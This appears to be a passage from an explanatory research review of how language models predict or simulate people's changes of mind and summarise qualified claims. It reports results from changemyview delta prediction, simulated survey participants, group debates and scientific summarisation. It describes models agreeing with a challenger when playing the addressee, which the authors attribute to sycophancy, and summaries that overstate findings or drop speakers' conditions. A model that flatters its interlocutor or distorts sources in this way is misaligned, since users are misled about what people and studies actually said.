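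Eight models judged every reply separately: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the first-person condition, the prompt told the model that it was the original poster, showed it the post and the reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The model had to answer true or false and justify its answer. It never saw the poster's own response, so it had to predict the poster's reaction.

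Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as follows:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. pₑ is 0.5 because half the replies had won deltas, so a model that answered without reading them would agree with the posters about half the time, however often it answered "true". GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa. It agreed with the posters on 58.9% of replies, which gives (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, with about 54% agreement.

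The totals combine opposite kinds of error. GLM-4.7 was the most reluctant to change its view, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the most willing. Chen and colleagues report errors as a share of all judgments, which the table below converts into shares of the successful and unsuccessful replies. The table also includes Gemini's results from a second condition, in which it played an observer.

| Model and role | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | All replies it judged persuasive |
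|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 61.8% | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 16.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 76.4% | 17.2% | 20.4% |

The correct figure for the last column is 50%. Four models, including GPT-5.5, tended to accept too many replies as persuasive, and three tended to accept too few. MiniMax-M2.5 made the two errors almost equally often, so it would have put the overall share of persuasive replies at 50.1% despite misjudging 43.5% of the individual replies. A researcher who checked only the total would have missed these errors.

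Random variation explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, seven of the eight models (all but MiniMax-M2.5) gave largely the same answers each time. The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the posters, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. A majority vote among several models might therefore repeat a shared mistake instead of cancelling it out.

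### The same reply from two points of view

In the observer condition, the model predicted, as an impartial outsider, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The definition of a delta stayed the same apart from the pronouns. All eight models rejected more of the successful replies and accepted fewer of the unsuccessful ones than before, and all leaned toward predicting no change. Gemini gave the same answer in both roles on only 41% of replies, while GLM-4.7, which had been hard to persuade from the start, did so on 90%.

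Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to. In their explanation, a model playing the poster tends to agree with the challenger because the argument is addressed to it, which isn't the case for a model observing the exchange. They don't test this directly, but the pattern fits. The pattern is also the reverse of what psychologists have found in people, who tend to think persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

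This effect is large enough to be a serious problem for anyone using a model to estimate how many people an argument would win over. Changing Gemini's role moves its estimate from one reply in five to four in five. Judgments about individual replies are untrustworthy in either role.

An earlier kind of forecast did no better. Freeborn and colleagues cut forum discussions off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely the poster was to change their opinion, on a scale from 1 to 10. They converted each answer k into a probability, (k − 1)/9, and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The larger model scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282. Rescaling the forecasts with a little real data lowered the scores to 0.238 and 0.236, still slightly worse than the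 reference forecast, which works out to about 0.231. Both models are older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so we can infer little about current models from this result.

### How hard is the question?

Agreement this low doesn't prove that models are worse than people at the task, because Chen and colleagues didn't ask other human readers to guess which replies had won deltas. In a pilot study for a related problem, Tan and colleagues showed people pairs of posts and asked which poster was open to persuasion. The participants did no better than random guessing.

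Whether a reply earns a delta depends partly on things outside its text. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. A late reply may make a good point that the poster has already conceded to somebody else. Chen and colleagues also label a reply unsuccessful if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion. A model that judged the argument perfectly would therefore get some of these cases wrong. Researchers can control who reads which argument by recruiting readers, as in one experiment where 391 people were shown forum comments.

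The prompt also contained two standards that can conflict. Models were to award a delta if the claim in the post "no longer fully represents what you believe", but the prompt added that the change could be "a total shift or a substantial adjustment". Once Ruth exempts disabled drivers, her original claim no longer fully represents her belief, but a strict reader might not call the change substantial. The forum's rule is looser and requires only a change "in some way", so a model that correctly predicted a small amendment could answer "false" and be marked wrong because the poster had followed that rule.

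This mismatch may account for some of GLM-4.7's rejections. It can't explain why Gemini accepted three quarters of the unsuccessful replies, since a stricter standard should have made it accept fewer. It also can't explain the gap between the two roles, because both used the same standard. Rerunning the test with the forum's own rule would show how much the wording matters.

Real discussions would also be harder in one respect, because successful replies are rare. If Gemini, playing the poster, kept the same error rates on 1,000 ordinary comments, 10 of which had won a delta, it would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 745 of the other 990. Many ordinary comments are probably easier to reject than the ones in the experiment, so it might wrongly accept fewer, but most of the comments it accepted would still be false alarms.

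### Which cues mislead the models

To find out what the models were responding to, Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' deltas and another to the judgments of all eight models playing the poster. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature had better odds of success, and a ratio below 1 means worse odds.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
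|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| External links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models both favour long replies with links. They disagree most clearly about replies that bring in new material. When a reply's vocabulary differed from the post's, posters were more likely to reward it and models were less likely to. For example, if Ruth's post was all about exhaust fumes, the neighbour's reply about wheelchairs and parking would share few words with it. Such a reply can add a condition to someone's view, but the models tended to undervalue it.

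Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive than posters to formatting such as bullet points, but this difference is weaker than it looks. The ratios are nearly the same, at 1.06 for posters and 1.05 for models. The result for posters narrowly missed statistical significance, but the regression for models used eight times as many judgments.

They also found that models were much more resistant when the original post was long and less resistant when it contained many words like "I" and "my", while these features made little or no difference to the posters. The experiment's design nearly guarantees the result for posters, because each post contributes as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones, so its length can't help to tell them apart. Length therefore shouldn't have affected the models' results in this test, but the comparison doesn't show whether people with long posts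 are harder to persuade in general.

Models also underrated emotional appeals. Replies that relied only on an emotional appeal won deltas 41.7% of the time, but the models accepted an average of 24.3% of them. This gap is a rough estimate because only about 60 replies, or 1% of the total, were of this type. Whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy had no clear effect on how well models and posters agreed.

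### Why the test can't detect an overstated change

A yes/no answer leaves out the size of a change, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 read each model's justification for its answer and rated how much change of belief the justification expressed. People who ranked pairs of justifications largely agreed with these ratings. The five strongest textual cues pointed in the same direction as before, so the findings about cues don't depend on the yes/no format.

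However, the score measures change in the models' justifications. No poster gave a number for how much their own view had changed, so the score couldn't be compared with a human rating. If GPT-5.1 gave a justification 80 out of 100, the real poster might have moved by 80 points or by 10.

The main results have the same limitation, because the label combines partial concessions with complete shifts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Suppose two models play the poster who complained about hit artists, and both answer "true". One writes that pop music has its uses after all, which is close to the poster's actual partial revision. The other writes that today's hit artists are excellent musicians, which is a reversal the poster never made. Both answers are scored as correct, so a model could agree with the posters on all 6,032 replies and still exaggerate every change among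 them.

The experiment is good evidence that these eight models were poor at predicting whether a reply would earn a delta. Gemini readily accepted arguments when it played the poster, which might suggest that it would also overstate how much people's views change. But that is a guess, because a model could accept too many arguments without exaggerating the effect of each one, or the reverse.

In a more direct test, human readers could sort a few hundred of the forum's explanations into reversals, modifications and concessions, and a model could then sort the same ones. The share of modifications and concessions that the model labelled as reversals would measure how often it overstates a change of mind, at least for people who explained themselves in writing.

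Another approach is to ask people for numerical ratings directly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before a persuasive conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and again at the end. The persuader argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Like the slider experiment with AI-written responses, the study measures persuasion as movement toward the persuader's side. Someone who starts at 80 and ends at 60 has moved 20 points toward the persuader but still agrees with the claim. If a model read the conversation and estimated the final rating at 30, it would be mistaking a partial revision for a reversal, and researchers could detect the error by comparing the estimate with the participant's own rating.

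## Do models that play a real person overstate how far that person moves?

Researchers can test whether a simulated participant moves as far as the person it stands for by asking both the same question before and after the same arguments. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, did this with 391 people in the UK. Each person rated three statements, about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2). For each statement, they then read three comments from r/changemyview, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

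Six language models then played each person. The prompt gave the model the person's first rating, their familiarity with the topic, demographic details such as age and occupation, their scores on a short personality test, and the same three comments. The model had to give the second rating.

| Model | Average error | Average difference (person minus model) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | −0.02 |
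| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The average error is the typical distance, in steps on the scale, between the model's second rating and the person's. The last column averages the signed differences, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model rates one person a step too high and another a step too low, its average difference is 0 and its average error is 1. GPT-5 Mini's average difference was the closest to 0 of the six models, but its average error was the second largest. After Pohl and colleagues corrected for testing six models, only Llama's average difference was statistically significant. They also found that some averages looked accurate because errors on one topic or set of comments offset errors on another.

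It would help to compare these errors with the error from predicting that nobody's rating changes. That prediction is hard to beat when many people give the same rating twice, as they did here.

### More movement, in smaller steps

The real people left their ratings unchanged far more often than the models playing them did, but those who changed their ratings tended to move further than the models, which usually moved by a single step. When unchanged ratings count as zero, the models moved slightly further on average, and the distance varied less from one simulated person to the next.

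For example, suppose seven of ten people stay where they are and three move by two steps, for an average of 0.6. If a model plays all ten, moving seven of them by one step and leaving three where they are, the average is 0.7. The two averages are close, but the model has moved at least four people who didn't move, and it has understated or missed every real change.

This is evidence against the simple claim that models turn partial revisions into reversals. On a five-point scale with neutral in the middle, going from "agree" to "disagree" takes two steps. A one-step move can make a supporter neutral, or weaken "strongly agree" to "agree", but it can't put anyone on the other side. Models that mostly move people by one step will therefore miss many real reversals, and the false changes they add will mostly be softenings. The totals could still include some larger false moves. Pohl and colleagues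 have released their data, so anyone could count the cases in which the real person stayed on one side but the model's version of them crossed to the other.

Most of the models also gave "neutral" more often than the people did and the two strongest answers less often. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, and GPT-5 Mini a partial one. Because each model started from the person's own first rating, the extra neutral answers must have come from the changes it made. The real ratings also shifted slightly toward balance after the comments, but not by as much. If Ruth had strongly agreed with closing the high street and then read three comments about it, a typical model playing her would answer "agree", whether or not her own rating had changed.

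The models were no better at identifying what had persuaded people. For each person and model, the researchers compared the two rankings of the three comments with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (N_c − N_d) / N

Three comments make three pairs, so N is 3. N_c is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and N_d is the number they put in opposite orders. If a person ranks the comments A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 0.33. The six models' average τ values were between −0.036 and 0.020, about what random rankings would produce. People often disagreed with each other about which comment was best, so their rankings would be hard for anyone to predict. The models, however, tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were playing. A model could therefore give the right rating for a person and still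 be poor at predicting which argument mattered to them.

One possible cause of the pull toward the middle is post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This might make the model more agreeable and therefore more neutral. Pohl and colleagues ran the same simulation on published versions of OLMo 3 from several points in post-training. The models didn't become consistently more or less accurate as post-training went on. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the test covers one family of models and measures overall accuracy rather than the use of neutral answers.

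### Guessing where a person starts

All the results so far depend on the model knowing the person's first rating. Many simulations instead give the model only a profile, such as "a 58-year-old woman with a degree and a part-time job", and let it work out what she thinks.

When Pohl and colleagues withheld people's first ratings, all six models guessed starting views whose distribution differed significantly from the real one, with too few people at the extremes. After each model read the comments and updated its guess, its second ratings were systematically off, even for the five models that had passed this test when given the real first ratings. Demographic details and personality scores were poor substitutes for a person's actual opinion. In a separate test on three of the models, removing those details while keeping the first rating made no consistent difference.

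*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and found a similar weakness. It simulated 341 people from an earlier experiment on statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. Each person had rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 4, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and then had a chance to change their rating. Each went through three rounds, which gives 1,023 cases. The researchers ran 12 openly available models through the same steps, describing each person only by demographic details and personality scores.

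The first ratings from the best of the 12 models had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real ones. Most of the models without a reasoning mode chose the midpoint most often, but every reasoning model most often chose 0, "strongly disagree". Two thirds of the statements were false, so the reasoning models' ratings may have reflected whether a statement was true instead of whether the particular person believed it.

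After seeing what others thought, the models changed their ratings more on average than the people did. Proma and colleagues also measured conformity, using the rank correlation between the change in a rating and the initial gap between that rating and the average rating of the peers shown. People scored about 0.32. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, from 0.34 to 0.55, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The twelfth, Qwen3-4B, scored −0.02.

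This correlation shows how reliably people move toward their peers, but little about how far they move. If everyone closed a tenth of the gap, the correlation would be perfect even though nobody had moved much. The models' larger average changes are also hard to interpret, because their first ratings differed from those of the people they were playing. For example, gpt-oss-20b had an average first rating of 1.45, compared with 2.25 for the people. Both were shown the same real peers, so a model that had guessed too low started further from them, and some of its apparent excess conformity may be a correction of that guess.

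### Three rounds of conversation

People in a meeting hear replies to what they say, and several small changes of mind can add up. DEBATE, the dataset whose six-point scale appeared earlier, records exchanges of this kind. Chuang and colleagues put people in the United States into groups of four and gave each group one statement, for example that euthanasia can be justified. Each person first rated the statement in private and explained the rating. In each of three rounds, they then wrote a short public post and had a four-minute text chat with a different member of the group. At the end they rated the statement in private again. The cleaned data cover 2,788 people in 697 groups and 107 topics.

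In the simulation, four copies of a model replaced the four people. Each copy received one person's demographic details, first private rating, explanation and first post. The copies then wrote all the remaining posts and messages, so each copy read what the others had written.

The main measure is the change in a group's spread:

ΔSD = SD(final ratings) − SD(first ratings)

SD is the standard deviation, which describes how far the four ratings typically lie from the group's average. A negative result means that the group's ratings moved closer together. In groups held back for testing, the result for real people's private ratings was −0.10, a slight convergence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it was −0.34. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further to predict messages that people in other groups had written. Its result was then −0.06, slightly less convergence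 than among people.

They repeated the test with two other small models, and also on topics that were not in the training data. Each arrow in the table runs from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

| | Change in private spread, new groups | Change in private spread, new topics | Average error in each person's change, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 → −0.06 | −0.47 → −0.12 | 1.73 → 0.90 |
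| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.67 → −0.30 | 1.48 → 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 → −0.22 | −0.62 → −0.20 | 1.26 → 1.18 |

Before fine-tuning, the groups simulated by all three models converged several times as much as groups of real people did. Fine-tuning removed most of the excess. The last column compares the change in each simulated participant's rating with the change in the real person's. Even after fine-tuning, the two differed by about one point on a six-point scale. Fine-tuning Mistral cut its groups' excess convergence by about two thirds but hardly reduced this error. A simulated group can therefore end with a realistic spread of ratings even though the wrong members moved.

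The public posts show the same pattern more weakly. Their spread changed by −0.08 among people and −0.18 for the original Llama, but the standard errors were 0.17 and 0.14, so the difference is uncertain. On new topics, the original Llama's posts converged no more than people's did. The private ratings are better evidence also because people and models chose them directly from the scale, whereas another model had to judge the stance of each post.

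A group whose views converge needn't end up in the middle. Four people who start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 could finish at 3, 3, 4 and 4, or at 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the final spread would be the same. To distinguish these outcomes, Chuang and colleagues tabulated how often people moved from each point on the scale to each other point. Real people with extreme views tended to keep them, while the original Llama moved too many such people toward the middle. The overall pattern was a pull toward the middle, as it was with the single set of comments in the UK experiment.

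The simulated participants also reacted too strongly to their first partner. People moved toward their partner's view as well, only less. A formula known as the DeGroot model gives an idea of how much less:

new view = α × own view + (1 − α) × partner's view

For private views, an α of 0.924 fitted the human data best. By this formula, someone at 1 who reads a post from a partner at 6 moves to 0.924 × 1 + 0.076 × 6, or about 1.4. The formula describes a typical response, so it doesn't show that some people didn't move at all and a few moved a long way.

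### From 1 to 6

Even when ratings move toward the middle on average, some individuals may not move. In one of DEBATE's published transcripts, the topic is the statement that news organisations are doing well at reporting on government leaders and officials. One person starts at 1, "certainly disagree", because billionaires own the big outlets and profit from division. In the third round, a partner remarks that people do get quite a lot of information despite the agendas. The person answers, "We do get more information than ever before", but adds that much of it is biased. Despite this concession, the person's final private rating is still 1.

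The original Llama begins with the same rating, explanation and first post. Its conversations soon turn to remedies such as fact-checkers, more openness and support for small independent publishers. By the second round, the simulated person posts that corporate control is perhaps not an insurmountable problem. At the end, the person strongly agrees with the statement and gives a rating of 6, the furthest they could have moved.

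The simulation's reasons don't support that rating, because they are proposals for improving the news, and the statement was about how good the news is now. A person could move from "the news is beyond repair" to "these reforms might help" and still think that today's reporting is terrible. That would be a real partial revision, perhaps worth one point on the scale or none, but the simulation turned it into a complete reversal. The fine-tuned Llama, playing the same person, complained about billionaires throughout and ended with a rating of 1.

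Chuang and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate what fine-tuning changes, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are, but it does show one way they can happen. Over several rounds, agreeable remarks about a related question can replace discussion of the original one, and the final rating then reflects views on the related question instead.

### Big swings for weak reasons

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* reports another reversal. In this study, people rated a claim after each message from a persuader. The researchers also built simulated participants, the simplest of which was a model told in a very short prompt to reply as the participant and report its agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 1. It started from the participant's first rating and had no description of the person.

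The researchers tested whether this participant would respond to anything at all by pairing it with a persuader that only repeated one sentence, saying that the claim was true or that it was false. They compared this persuader with GPT-5, which made real arguments. On the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated participant started at 0.0273. It moved to 0.0300 after GPT-5's arguments and to 0.9200 after the repeated sentence.

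The researchers present this as a bad case, and it is far from typical. Across 27 claims, the participant moved an average of 0.076 more for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. It is also unclear what happened in the extreme case. The paper labels it "opposes stance", which might mean the persuader was arguing against the claim. If so, the participant moved away from the persuader's side, and may have reported its agreement with the persuader's sentence rather than with the claim.

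Even the small average is a bad sign, because an argument should normally move someone more than a bare assertion. When the researchers ranked six persuaders by how far they moved this participant, the repeated sentence came second, ahead of four current models. It came first with a related participant, whose prompt also listed some beliefs connected to the claim, and last with a third version, which kept an explicit record of its beliefs. The study didn't test the repeated sentence on people, so we don't know how far it would move them, but it would be surprising if they found it more persuasive than GPT-5.

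Large swings can also depend on the direction of persuasion. The participant with the list of related beliefs started at 0.01 on whether felons should regain the right to vote, and a persuader in favour moved it to 0.93. When it started at 0.99 and the persuader argued against, it didn't move. Either conversation alone would have given a misleading picture of how easy the participant was to persuade.

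Some of the real people in the same study changed their ratings a lot. The researchers sorted 84 of them into two groups by how their ratings changed during a conversation about whether social media makes people stupid. One group of 44 people moved an average of about 4 points out of 100 toward the persuader. The other 40 people moved an average of about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. A shift of 44 points would take many people across the midpoint. A simulated participant that never moved far would misrepresent the second group as badly as the internet-censorship case would misrepresent the first.

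The researchers also gave each simulated participant a real person's starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar ones. The average error was 0.145 for the short prompt, 0.145 for the prompt with related beliefs and 0.143 for the version with an explicit record. Using one real person's outcome to predict another's gave an error of 0.151, so by this test the short prompt did about as well as using another person's outcome. The comparison involved a single claim and fairly few people, and its error score averages over several beliefs, so it can't overturn the other findings. It does suggest that the odd behaviour under bare assertion may not appear when a competent persuader makes ordinary arguments.

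Changing somebody else's message can also change a simulated participant's stance. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, took 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. They hid one user's last message and asked a model to infer whether that user was positive, neutral or negative about the AI under discussion. In 78% of cases, its answer matched the stance it inferred from the full conversation. They then rewrote another user's last message and asked again.

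With the labels coded as −1, 0 and 1, paraphrasing that message shifted the inferred stance by an average of −0.04. Adding arguments favourable to the AI model shifted it by 0.45, and replacing the message with a meme shifted it by 0.49. It is reassuring that rewording alone had little effect. The other two shifts are harder to judge, because nobody showed the revised messages to the real users. A favourable argument might well have changed some of their minds, though perhaps not by nearly half a label on average. Zhang and colleagues say that they are testing how sensitive the simulation is, and that a test of real opinion change would need data from people.

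### Why do the results differ?

These studies got different results for how far simulated participants move. In the UK experiment they moved in small steps, in DEBATE their opinions converged too much, and in the belief-tracing study they occasionally moved from one end of the scale to the other. Because the studies differ in many ways, the most useful evidence comes from tests in which one research team changed only one factor.

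Giving a model the person's starting view clearly helps. In the UK experiment, one model was biased when it had the starting view, compared with six when it didn't. DEBATE found a similar effect with GPT-4o mini. The spread of private ratings fell by 0.32 when the model could see the person's first private rating and first post, and by 0.59 when it couldn't. The model seems to drift toward what the others are saying unless it is reminded of what the person originally thought. But knowing the starting view isn't enough, since the Llama that went from 1 to 6 and the participant that went from 0.03 to 0.92 both had one.

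The number of rounds matters as well. In a second version of the DEBATE test, the models saw people's actual messages instead of their own earlier output, and their errors were consistently smaller. Pohl and colleagues predict this effect and call it *simulation drift*. Each round begins from the views the last one produced, so an error in the first round becomes a false starting point in the second, and small errors can accumulate in one direction. If a model softens someone's view by one step each time they read something, a firm supporter on a five-point scale will be neutral after two rounds and opposed after three, though no single step looks like a reversal. Nobody has traced this sequence in the data, but it would reconcile the small steps in the UK experiment with the large total movements elsewhere.

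Model size explains less. In extra tests on two families of models, Pohl and colleagues found that average error generally fell as models grew, but systematic bias showed no such trend. The largest Gemma 4 model had an average error of 0.69 and the best Qwen3.5 model 0.78. In the 12-model study, Proma and colleagues conclude that larger models were not always better. The largest Gemma, gpt-oss and Llama models had conformity scores closer to people's than the smallest ones in the same families, which suggests some advantage, but the Qwen models followed no clear order. Size may account for some of the gap between DEBATE and the UK experiment, because the three models with detailed DEBATE results are all small. It can't account for all of it, since Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6.

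Prompts probably matter more than these studies can show. In the 12-model study, the prompt for the second rating asked for a rationale "explaining your update", which implies that the rating will change. Pohl and colleagues suspect that models change ratings so often because training them to follow instructions makes them tend to act whenever a prompt mentions the possibility of acting. They didn't test this. A simple test would be to run the same cases with a prompt that says most people keep their rating.

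How far the models moved depended on the wording of the statement. Half the people in the UK experiment saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", and half saw the opposite claim. Support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in the two groups after the comments, 0.43 and 0.36 points. When Gemini 3 Flash played the same people, support fell by 0.54 with the first wording and by 0.05 with the second. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap, with falls of 0.50 and 0.13. A researcher who used only one wording could have concluded either that Gemini exaggerates change or that it shows almost none. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made no clear difference to bias in the UK experiment, and the excess convergence in DEBATE remained at every temperature the researchers tried.

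Finally, the studies use different answer scales. The simulated-stance audit could record only changes of label, while the belief-tracing study used a scale from 0 to 1 and recorded shifts of both 0.003 and 0.89. DEBATE has no neutral option, so a pull toward the middle shows up as too many people leaning one way or the other.

A coarse scale might create some of the extra movement. Suppose a comment leaves a person slightly less sure. The person will probably tick "agree" again, because "neutral" would be further from the truth. A model that represents the same slight doubt can express it only by moving a full step, and it may do so if its instructions draw attention to change. Asking people and models for ratings from 0 to 100 would show whether the extra steps shrink to a few points.

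## Do summaries keep a speaker's doubts and conditions?

A model that summarises a conversation has the speakers' own words, so it should report a partial change of mind more accurately than a model that plays a person. But it has to shorten those words, and it can easily cut a condition such as "unless costs fall".

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models' summaries preserve partial changes of mind. Such a test would have a model summarise transcripts of such changes and count how often the summaries present each person's view as reversed, unchanged or correctly qualified. The nearest evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers and from errors that annotators have marked in summaries of everyday conversations.

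### Scientific findings without their limits

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether models' summaries made broader claims than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Claude. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts of scientific papers and 600 summarised full medical articles.

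They classed a text as *generalised* if its conclusions had at least one of three features, and as *restricted* if they had none:

- A generic statement, which describes a whole category without a word like "many" or a figure like "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense. "The treatment reduced pain" describes the people in a trial, while "the treatment reduces pain" describes people in general.
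- A recommendation to act, such as advice that doctors should use the treatment.

Two experts coded the texts. A third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the experts (kappas between 0.79 and 0.95).

The table shows what share of 100 medical abstracts, and of some of the models' summaries of them, had generalised conclusions. For the last column, the prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

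| | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

According to one abstract, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In the summary by Llama 3.3 70B, the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That claim leaves out the weekly dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

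The models narrowed conclusions much less often than they broadened them. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed those of three. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, with no statistically significant differences. However, 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalised conclusions, twice the share among the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the summaries were faithful.

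Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with expert summaries of the same papers, published in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, that odds ratio would put the models' share at about 76%, which is less than twice as high. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

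Asking for accuracy raised the overall odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, but they haven't tested this. A secretary who adds "be accurate" to a prompt can't assume that the summary will keep the conditions people stated. A specific instruction, such as "keep every condition", might work better, but it wasn't among the three prompts in the study. Setting the temperature to 0, the least random setting, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

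No one seems to have repeated this test on models released in 2026, so the rates may be out of date. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic claims. It warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept, but it doesn't measure how often current models do so.

### From "in this sample" to "unless costs fall"

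A summary can make a claim too broad by dropping a phrase that limits where it applies. If Imran says he is against a new night bus unless costs fall, the summary "Imran is against the night bus" also covers a future in which they have fallen. Similarly, changing "in this sample, the drug lowered blood pressure" to "the drug lowers blood pressure" extends the claim to patients who weren't in the trial. A model that often drops such limits from research findings may well drop conditions from people's opinions too, though this is an inference from one kind of text to another.

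The broader claim about the drug could still be correct, since further trials might show that it lowers blood pressure in everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't try to judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. But more evidence about buses couldn't make "Imran is against the night bus, whatever it costs" accurate, because the sentence is a report of what he said.

Dropping a condition can also put a person on either side of an issue, whereas removing "in this sample" from a scientific claim only makes it broader. Imran might have expressed much the same view by saying "I'd back the night bus if costs fell", which a careless summarizer could shorten to "Imran backs the night bus". If he had come to the meeting as a firm opponent, dropping the condition from his original wording would hide his partial change of mind, while dropping it from this version would report a reversal that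 never happened.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broadly the summaries stated claims, not how confidently. They note that the models' broad claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may", so a summary can keep a doubt and still lose a condition.

One small study, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), compared the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2 7B, a small and fairly old model. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I feel that", made up a smaller share of the words in the summaries than in the transcripts, while formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", made up a larger share. The share of words expressing certainty also fell, so the summaries weren't simply more confident. These counts don't show whether the summaries kept any particular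 doubt.

The change in style may still affect how readers judge a speaker. A second model classified each video as medically sound or misleading. It mistook one of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made misleading videos seem more coherent and authoritative. Changing a person's "I dunno, maybe" to "it is possible that" might likewise make them seem to have reached a considered judgment.

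### Errors in summaries of conversations

Two errors seem especially likely to distort a partial change of mind. One is a change of modality, such as when "might" becomes "will" or "could live with it" becomes "wants it". TofuEval, an earlier dataset of dialogue summaries, has a category for errors of tense and modality. The other is exaggeration, such as when Ruth's new doubt about trade becomes a conviction that the closure will ruin the shops.

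For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and trained annotators checked the summaries for ten types of error. One type, "changed meaning", includes exaggeration, questions rewritten as statements, and misread idioms. The table below gives the published rates most relevant to people's views, with invented examples from Ruth's meeting.

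| Error | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a whole turn | No mention of Ruth's remark about disabled drivers | 29.7% |
| Leaving out any detail at all | "Ruth set a condition", without saying what it was | 73.4% |
| Presenting a speaker's claim as fact | "The closure will hurt trade" instead of "the shopkeeper expects it to" | 20.8% |
| At least one distortion or invention, including changed meaning | "Ruth now opposes the closure" | 70.3% |

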